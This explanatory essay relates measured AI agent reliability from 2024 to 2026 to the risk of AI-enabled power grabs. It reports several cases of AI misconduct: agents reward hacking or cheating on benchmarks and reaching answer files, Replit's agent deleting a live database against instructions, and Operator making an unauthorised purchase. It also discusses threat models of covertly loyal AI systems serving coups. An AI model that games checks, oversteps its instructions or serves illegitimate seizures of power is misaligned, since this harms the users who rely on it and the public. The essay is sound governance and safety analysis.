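# What measured AI agent reliability from 2024 to 2026 implies for power grabs

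## What a power grab requires and why AI reliability matters

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain or keep political power by illegitimate means. In a military coup, officers use or threaten force to replace the government. An elected leader can work more slowly, filling the courts and legislature with loyalists until no checks on the leader's power remain. Political scientists call this an executive coup or self-coup. A company that controls very capable AI might also use it to overpower or capture a state, though this is a theoretical possibility without precedent.

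Whether AI makes such attempts easier depends on its reliability, meaning how dependably it does what its user asked across repeated runs, changed conditions and long tasks. People plotting to seize a government can delegate to AI only the work it will do properly, and some of the work allows no second try. Engineers usually measure reliability in other settings, but measurements published between 2024 and 2026 give a partial picture of which work plotters might be able to delegate.

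### Why plotters have needed other people

To carry out a coup, a general has to convince other soldiers that it will succeed, and merely announcing it is not enough. Tom Davidson, who studies the political risks of AI at the research organisation Forethought, explained why in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers dread fighting each other and want to end up on the winning side. Many may dislike the government, but it stays in power because each expects the others to defend it. Plotters try to change that expectation. They take over a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and they occupy important buildings. Sometimes they gather the commanders in a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, every officer there has a new reason to think the coup will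 succeed.

A tenth of an army may prevail over a majority that prefers the old government, as long as the members of that majority cannot find out that they are in the majority. But the tenth must act, the rest must stand aside, and the country has to function afterwards. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent after a military coup spread so widely that the new rulers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

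Elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power need different helpers, and for longer. They need legislators who support them, judges who don't intervene, and officials who carry out their orders. They also need an ideology respectable enough to keep these people united. Venezuela, Davidson's main example, had been a healthy democracy for decades, and it took years to become what most observers considered an authoritarian state by 2020.

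*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes the dependence more generally. Rulers have relied on a coalition of commanders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, while ordinary people have kept some leverage because the state needed their labour, military service and cooperation. Large undertakings of any kind also require convincing many people that the work is at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million.

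### The claim that AI could replace them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, yet mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A robot soldier has only the loyalties somebody builds into it. If a head of state can insist that military systems obey him or her, nobody in the ranks is left to refuse an unlawful order. The same is true of an office where AI systems have replaced civil servants.

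The loyalty might also be secret. The head of a leading AI company could replace most of the staff with obedient AI systems, then order them to build successors that covertly serve one person. Those successors would pass the loyalty on to later generations, including systems that an army eventually bought. Even without hidden loyalties, a few people could keep for themselves systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. AI would not have to replace everyone, either. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a tenth of the military's AI systems might be enough for a power grab if the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

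All this concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including AI that can do physical work through robots. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the systems of that time were too limited to help significantly with a coup. The measurements from 2024 to 2026 cover systems that people could run and test in those years, so their scores neither confirm nor refute a forecast about AI that is better than any expert. They can show which parts of the work plotters could hand over to AI now, and whether the April 2025 judgement still holds, given how quickly the field has moved since.

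One part of the Forethought argument concerns AI closer to existing systems. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents, or watch many more people, without robot soldiers. This work may not require superhuman skill, but it does require making a very large number of small decisions correctly and as instructed.

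The argument that AI could enable a power grab assumes that the AI is reliable. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* states this openly, starting from a world in which AI "reliably does what its operators want". Davidson and colleagues assume slightly less. They think that plotters who wrongly believed their AI systems were loyal might still take power and later lose it to those systems. But the plotters would have to believe the systems were loyal, and obvious misbehaviour would deter many of them. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* observed that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, since they cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time.

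The success of a power grab may also depend on who else has the technology. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power grabs among the world's most pressing problems, but acknowledges that competition between developers could give equally capable systems to many groups, including the plotters' opponents.

### Aid and replacement

Most of the systems that researchers have tested are language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, until the job is finished or abandoned. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two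 runs of the same request can take different steps and end differently.

People can use an AI agent as an aid and check its work, or as a replacement that acts without review. The same error rate matters far more in the second case. In a hypothetical example, an agent decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If a clerk reviews every decision and catches 95 of those errors, the office issues 5 wrong decisions instead of 100.

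A clerk who checks an AI agent's decisions is a problem for plotters, because the clerk can see what the decisions are for and can stall, refuse or talk to a journalist. An agent that needs checking therefore preserves some of the human restraint that Davidson and colleagues fear losing, though perhaps not much. If one loyal reviewer can check the decisions that ten clerks used to write, plotters need the cooperation of 90% fewer people, even though the agent is still supervised. For any political task, it is therefore useful to know how many people would be needed to check the agent's work.

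That depends partly on what a mistake costs. A clumsy propaganda post costs almost nothing. A message about the plot sent to the wrong colonel may end it. It depends also on whether anyone can see the mistake coming. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or behaving the same way when the same task comes round again;
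- robustness, or coping when a tool fails or somebody words the request differently;
- predictability, or expressing confidence that matches actual success;
- safety, which in their narrow usage means limited harm when something does go wrong.

A reviewer needs to read only the cases an agent marks as doubtful if the agent's stated confidence is accurate, but has to read every case if the agent is confidently wrong.

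Rabanser and colleagues' examples of failures in real use include Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases the developers had previously judged the agent capable. The researchers deliberately exclude hostile interference from their measurements. In a power grab, opponents would be trying to make the plotters' agents fail, so reliability scores from undisturbed tests probably overstate what an agent could do for the plotters.

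### Inability, inconsistency and refusal

An AI system can fail its user because it cannot do the task, because it does the task only on some attempts, or because it refuses. A single score does not separate these causes. An agent that scores 60% may complete the same six tasks out of ten every time, or it may complete each of the ten on three attempts in five. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not distinguish the two. Plotters would much prefer the first agent, because they could give it the six tasks and find people for the other four. They could not safely give the second agent any important task without someone watching it.

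A model may also refuse work that it could do very well, and developers intend this. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The passage likens Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and directs it to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. If models behaved this way under pressure, they would provide some of the restraint that came from the human subordinates they replaced.

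A written intention to refuse doesn't establish a model's refusal rate, the share of requests it actually declines. Anthropic acknowledges in the same constitution that Claude typically cannot verify who is asking, and it warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Political requests are even harder to judge. Davidson and colleagues note that there is no sharp line between some work towards a coup and legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern of misuse may become visible only over many sessions.

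What plotters can do about a failure also depends on its kind. If a model cannot do a task, they must wait for a better model or go back to using people. If it does the task inconsistently, they can partly compensate by checking its work and making repeated attempts, though this takes labour and time. If it refuses, they can turn to other models, including open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them without supervision.

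### Seven political tasks

Taking power involves many kinds of work, and an AI agent could be reliable at one and useless at another. The table lists seven tasks. Evidence is direct if someone has observed or tested AI doing the task or a close simulation of it, and indirect if it comes only from AI's performance on other work.

| Task | Use in a power grab | Evidence, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing propaganda | Filling news sites and social media with useful or misleading material | Direct: reports of real campaigns |
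| Persuading individuals | Winning over voters, officials or soldiers | Direct: experiments with human participants |
| Monitoring critics | Finding and following opponents | Direct: reports of state use |
| Breaking into networks | Stealing secrets or disrupting communications | Direct: simulated attacks and reports of real ones |
| Running administrative offices | Doing without civil servants who might refuse or leak | Indirect: tests on business tasks and companies' experience |
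| Planning a seizure of power | Choosing allies, timing and legal pretexts | Indirect: tests of long tasks in other fields |
| Directing armed force | Doing without officers and soldiers | Indirect: general findings on agents' errors |

Much of what outsiders know about the use of AI for propaganda and monitoring comes from threat reports, in which an AI developer or security firm describes misuse it has detected. These reports are direct evidence that people use AI for these purposes, but not that it works dependably. A report can establish that an official asked a model for a hundred posts, but seldom how many the official discarded or whether anyone believed the rest.

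The closest case to administration that Rabanser and colleagues mention is a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, but answering questions is a small part of running an office. Planning is harder to assess. Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, but that he expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, where software can grade answers automatically and models can learn from the grades. The success of a political plan depends on how a whole society responds, and it may take years to learn whether the plan was good. This makes planning hard to test as well as to train, which helps explain why there is so little evidence on it. Davidson and colleagues described the military AI of early 2025 as built to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping its use lawful.

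The published evidence comes from several kinds of source. Timed tests estimate an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that it is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Repeated trials measure how often an agent can repeat a success, and studies of long tasks show how its errors accumulate. Researchers also give models political requests and count the refusals. Experiments on persuasion and on simulated networks test abilities closer to the political tasks, but under controlled conditions that a real attempt would not have. Threat reports describe real operations, but their publishers see only the misuse they catch and choose what to disclose. Organisations that use agents also report how the agents perform in ordinary work, including actions that nobody authorised. Specialists who accept most of these findings still disagree about what they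 imply.

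## How long a task AI agents can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons is now among the most widely quoted evidence of what agents can do alone. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% has an even chance of finishing a task that would take that person two hours. People often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can run unattended, but when an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

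When a job is too long for an AI agent, somebody has to split it up and put the results together. Agents that can complete longer jobs therefore reduce the number of people who need to know about a plot.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

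Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR estimates the times for tasks that have no usable human times, often because nobody tried them or nobody succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time.

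Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a further check for reward hacking, which is when an agent passes without doing the work as intended. Human reviewers examine suspicious runs and can change their scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

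S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a human time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which predicted success is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β by logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

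METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80% therefore requires tasks about a tenth as long. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, which means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The fitted curve predicts success on about 93% of ten-minute tasks and about a third of tasks that take a person 40 hours.

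A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to days

The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before a correction that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%.

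| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
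| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and noted that its tasks could not support measurements above 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon was about 3 hours 6 minutes.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models and added tasks estimated to take humans much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is secondhand, and earlier estimates near the top of METR's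 range had wide margins of error. If it is roughly right, the leading model's time horizon has grown about twentyfold since April 2025, when o3 was new and Davidson and colleagues judged AI too limited to help significantly with a coup.

The estimated growth rate depends on the start date. METR calculated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (roughly 3.6 times a year), every 131 days since 2023 (roughly 7 times a year) and every 89 days since 2024 (roughly 17 times a year). A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives growth of about 10 times a year for the recent period and about 3 times a year before 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update, which also works out to 10 times a year.

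The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from re-estimating models METR had already measured. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

### Why the longest readings are the least certain

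To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that agents couldn't do. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, so few tasks were left that could show where its ability ended. This is why the interval is so wide, from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

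The longest tasks also had the least reliable human timings. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours might take a person four. The highest estimates are also likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

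A handful of tasks can change a result just as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have been trained on them. Excluding these tasks made little difference to most models' 50% horizons but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research problems on which the model had scored very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

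Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty term that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, and removing it produced the 20% correction. METR also arrived at three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. How those runs are scored matters to users because an agent that satisfies the scoring program without doing the job has still failed them.

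None of these problems is large enough to explain away the rise since 2023. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is more than forty times the top of GPT-4's. But the problems do make the estimates too uncertain to support an argument that depends on whether the best agent's horizon is 10 hours or 40.

### How far the 80% horizon moves

People plotting a power grab would care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one, but the 80% estimate depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve assigns almost no probability to such failures by a strong model. A few of them therefore flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

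Barry demonstrated the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Some of the other reasonable curves he tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and others raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's published 80% horizons may therefore be too low.

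Jonas Moss found a much larger effect by accounting for how much tasks that take a person equally long can differ in difficulty for an AI. Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Moss gave each task its own difficulty, on top of what its length would predict. This separated two success curves, one for a typical task of a given length and one averaged over all tasks of that length. The average curve is flatter because it includes unexpectedly hard tasks, so it reaches 80% only at much shorter lengths. The 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two curves. The average curve applies when someone gives an agent unfamiliar work and can't tell whether it is typical.

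Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Using 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the AIs. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's, mostly for systems of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the different curves nearly coincide. They warn that longer tasks may not follow the same trend, and that an extra ten hours of human time could add a great deal of difficulty or hardly any. This warning also applies to the November update.

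Even if an agent's 80% horizon were measured precisely, the agent would still fail one in five tasks of that length. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

### From software to politics

When METR examined fields other than software, it found similar exponential growth in agents' time horizons, but at different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If agents' horizon in some kind of political work were a hundredth of their horizon in software, an agent with a 40-hour horizon on code would have a 24-minute horizon on that work. Nobody has measured this ratio for any of the political tasks that plotters would need done.

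There may be no meaningful ratio to measure, because a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that this holds well for METR's software tasks as a whole, but they cite two exceptions. METR found little connection between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of paid work. Politics may well be another exception, since a note sounding out a colonel takes a minute to write but could be far harder to get right than a fifty-page briefing.

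Automatic scoring overstates agents' abilities even in software. METR asked maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Some changes broke unrelated code, some ignored the project's conventions, and some didn't fix the fault. The maintainers could examine working software and say what was wrong with each change, but nobody could give such prompt and specific feedback on an agent's plan for dividing the opposition.

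Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's list of differences between its tests and real work. Programs score every task, which leaves less room for value judgements. No task involves other autonomous agents, whether as partners or rivals. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Each of these differences is larger for a power grab than for office work. An agent repairing a program can run it, read the error message and try again without penalty, but plotters who fail to recruit a general cannot undo the attempt. The program also stays the same between attempts, whereas a government that suspects a coup will change its guards and arrest people.

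Context widens the gap further. METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can understand them from the instructions alone, and it compares the professionals it times to new hires or freelancers. Much political work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which minister resents which, or whose promises can be trusted. An experienced aide already has this knowledge, but an agent would have to get it from the people it was supposed to replace.

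METR's original study found that agents scored lower on untidy tasks, such as those with irreversible mistakes or unclear measures of success, but were improving on them about as fast as on tidy ones. Agents could therefore be getting better at political work at a similar pace, though nobody knows how good they were at it to begin with. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, which goes too far if it means that time horizons contain no information about other work.

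More recent tests suggest that AI agents are starting from a low level at work that requires judgement. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI had tested six models on tasks its own staff do. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard it expects of an employee. These tests cover research work, but political planning is more like assessing arguments and deciding what is worth finding out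 than it is like debugging.

Agents can do poorly at open-ended work even when the scoring is perfect. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR's very uncertain estimate was that each further 1% gain in speed would cost about $2,500 in human labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training further. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked. Agents were better value than people only on budgets of up to $3,300, and some models were not better value on any budget. None of the six was from the newest generation, which could do better.

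Figures from inside AI companies suggest the same thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that agents manage much shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than on METR's benchmark. He also says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The companies chose what to measure and publish, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, their employees are expert users working largely in the field where AI is strongest, so a group of officers or party officials would be unlikely to get more out of the same agents.

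Limits on task length constrain plotters more in some kinds of work than in others. Breaking into networks is closest to what METR tests, since its collection includes cybersecurity problems, though a real target has defenders. Length is hardly an obstacle for propaganda, monitoring and most office administration. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately, and the same applies to a ministry that processes a thousand applications. An agent doing that work needs to handle each short case correctly every time. Planning a seizure of power, however, is a single long task whose parts depend on one another. The choice of allies affects the timing, and the timing affects which legal pretext is available. A long horizon would be most valuable to plotters for this kind of work, but METR's software tasks provide the least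 evidence about it.

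## How often agents repeat a success

A time horizon predicts how often an agent succeeds on tasks of a given length, but not whether it would succeed again on the same task. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know whether it will repeat a success. For example, an official who has watched an agent handle one type of permit application correctly wants it to handle the next hundred of that type correctly too.

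### Counting repeated runs

The all-runs success rate, written pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of k attempts at the same task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. The relevant measure is pass@k when somebody can review the attempts and pick out a good one, and pass^k when nobody checks them.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and each run is independent. It succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, and at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. Now suppose the agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. For a task picked at random, both probabilities are then 80%, however many times the agent tries.

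Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks and found that the runs systematically departed from independence. They also cite an early result from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. GPT-4o completed 61% of its retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been about 2% if the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, and 61% if GPT-4o had failed the same tasks every time. It could evidently do some tasks dependably and many others only some of the time.

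### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, whose four-part definition of reliability appeared earlier, have carried out the broadest test of it. They studied 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, consists of questions on which people usually score above 90%, but which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The team used 165 of them. The second set was the airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of these 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

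Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's choice of words where possible. Runs can still diverge, because small differences in how the hardware rounds and schedules calculations can change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different series of actions.

To vary the conditions, the team then reworded each instruction five times in the style of someone typing in a hurry, with typos and abbreviations. They made 20% of tool calls fail, mostly through timeouts and server errors, and they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation or refunding the wrong amount.

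The team publishes its scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table shows the range of scores across the 15 agents for seven of the measures, where 1 is perfect.

| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in all five runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions across runs | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
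| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | Higher confidence in successes than in failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The least accurate agent completed only 17% of tasks but scored 0.80, higher than ten agents that were more accurate. Plotters choosing an agent would have to consider accuracy as well as this score.

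Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The team suggests that the fixed structure of τ-bench's customer service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reported the same pattern over 18 months. The conclusion still held after newer models were added and a mistake in the consistency formula was corrected. The earlier formula had given a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result.

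The dimensions improved unevenly. Recent models break fewer rules, and the most common violation is still a wrong charge or refund. They also state their confidence more accurately on average, but a model whose confidence is right on average may still be unable to pick out its own failures. Princeton's most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks, yet it scored 0.54 at giving its successes higher confidence than its failures, barely better than chance. A reviewer who read only the cases this agent marked as doubtful would miss many of its errors, so the plotters would need to keep more reviewers than they would expect from its accuracy.

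Most agents handled broken tools better than reworded requests. The worst-affected agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the same request was worded differently. Newer models generally did only a little better. This is a serious problem for an office that receives requests from the public, because people phrase the same request in different ways.

Greater capability seems to bring some reliability with it, though more slowly than a buyer would expect from the accuracy figures. In the scores reported by Rabanser and colleagues, the six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability, and the four most accurate have the most consistent outcomes. But smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a problem. One might object that reliability needs no separate measurement, because an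 agent that is right every time is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from that point.

The researchers acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might have produced different results. A language model judged whether agents broke rules, and it may have made mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The 26 airline tasks are a small sample, and the newest model dates from May 2026.

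Faulty tests can distort such results in either direction. When the team removed the airline tasks that had errors, nearly every agent looked safer and better at judging its own success, because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could reach a file containing the answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that host them. They blocked access to both for the final version.

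### Why METR's runs look steadier

Agents seem to behave much more stably in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian examined the repeated runs of 26 AI systems on METR's software tasks. In 83% of the sets of runs, an agent either passed every run of a task or failed every one. The figure would have been about 60% if runs had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the system and the length of the task.

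Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length explain part of the gap. But even after giving each task its own difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian needed to allow for correlation between runs, because a system can be unusually good or bad at a particular task. They therefore treat further runs of the same task as partly redundant, so after seven failures, an eighth adds little information.

Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used the same data to estimate the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. Zhao reports that this horizon was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older set of tasks and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to about 5 hours. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, an agent would need an 84% success rate on each run to have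 an even chance of four straight successes. On the curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cut the 12-hour horizon to about 45 minutes. The measured reduction is much smaller, which means that an agent that completes a long task once can often do it again.

Runs launched together might agree simply because something affected them all, such as a server fault. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear sign that runs from the same batch agreed more. But the test was weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the effect at most 13% of the time.

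The Princeton and METR results are closer than they look, because the two teams summarised repeated runs differently. On the Princeton scale, any task on which the five runs disagree scores 0.36 or less. The four most accurate agents in the Princeton results scored between 0.81 and 0.87, which implies that all five of each agent's runs agreed on roughly 70% to 86% of tasks. That is similar to the 83% in METR's data. The lowest-scoring agent in the Princeton results scored 0.55, so its five runs must have agreed on only 30% to 53% of tasks.

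The teams also used different baselines, with Rabanser and colleagues measuring how far agents fall short of perfect repetition and Nguyen and Fithian measuring how far they depart from independent runs. An agent can be much more consistent than independent runs would be and still be too erratic to leave unsupervised.

The choice of tasks also affects how often an agent's runs agree. METR's tasks vary enormously in length, and the 26 systems include very weak ones, so many pairings of system and task were either trivial or hopeless, which makes it easy for every run to have the same result. On τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may phrase its replies differently each time, and on GAIA a web search can return different pages. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from the agent's surroundings. This is still relevant to plotters, whose agents would also have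 to deal with people and changing information. The Princeton results are probably the better guide to administrative work and conversations with officials, while METR's are closer to the work of breaking into networks.

### Retries and copies

If an agent fails the same tasks every time, a user can learn which ones they are and give them to people. Until the user has learned this, the agent's consistency is of little use. If a user gives five different tasks, chosen at random, to the agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks, all five will succeed only about 33% of the time, the same rate as for the agent whose runs are independent. A ministry can test an agent on thousands of old files before relying on it. Plotters would have to guess from the agent's record on other work how it would do on tasks that arise only once, such as an approach to a particular general.

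The Princeton results on rewording suggest that an agent's success with one wording of a request may not carry over to another. What they learn from trials can also go out of date, because a new version of the model can change which tasks it fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises retesting whatever a change of model, prompt or tool might affect, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. A group that depended on a commercial model would have to keep retesting without attracting the developer's attention.

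Retries work best against random failures. If an agent's runs are independent and each succeeds 80% of the time, the majority of five runs will be right about 94% of the time. If the agent fails on the same 20% of tasks every time, the majority will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single run. Even against random failures, a retry helps only if the first attempt did no damage and the right answer can be recognised, for example by a vote or a check. Someone producing propaganda can generate five versions of a post and publish the best, but retrying doesn't help with an order that has already gone out to the police.

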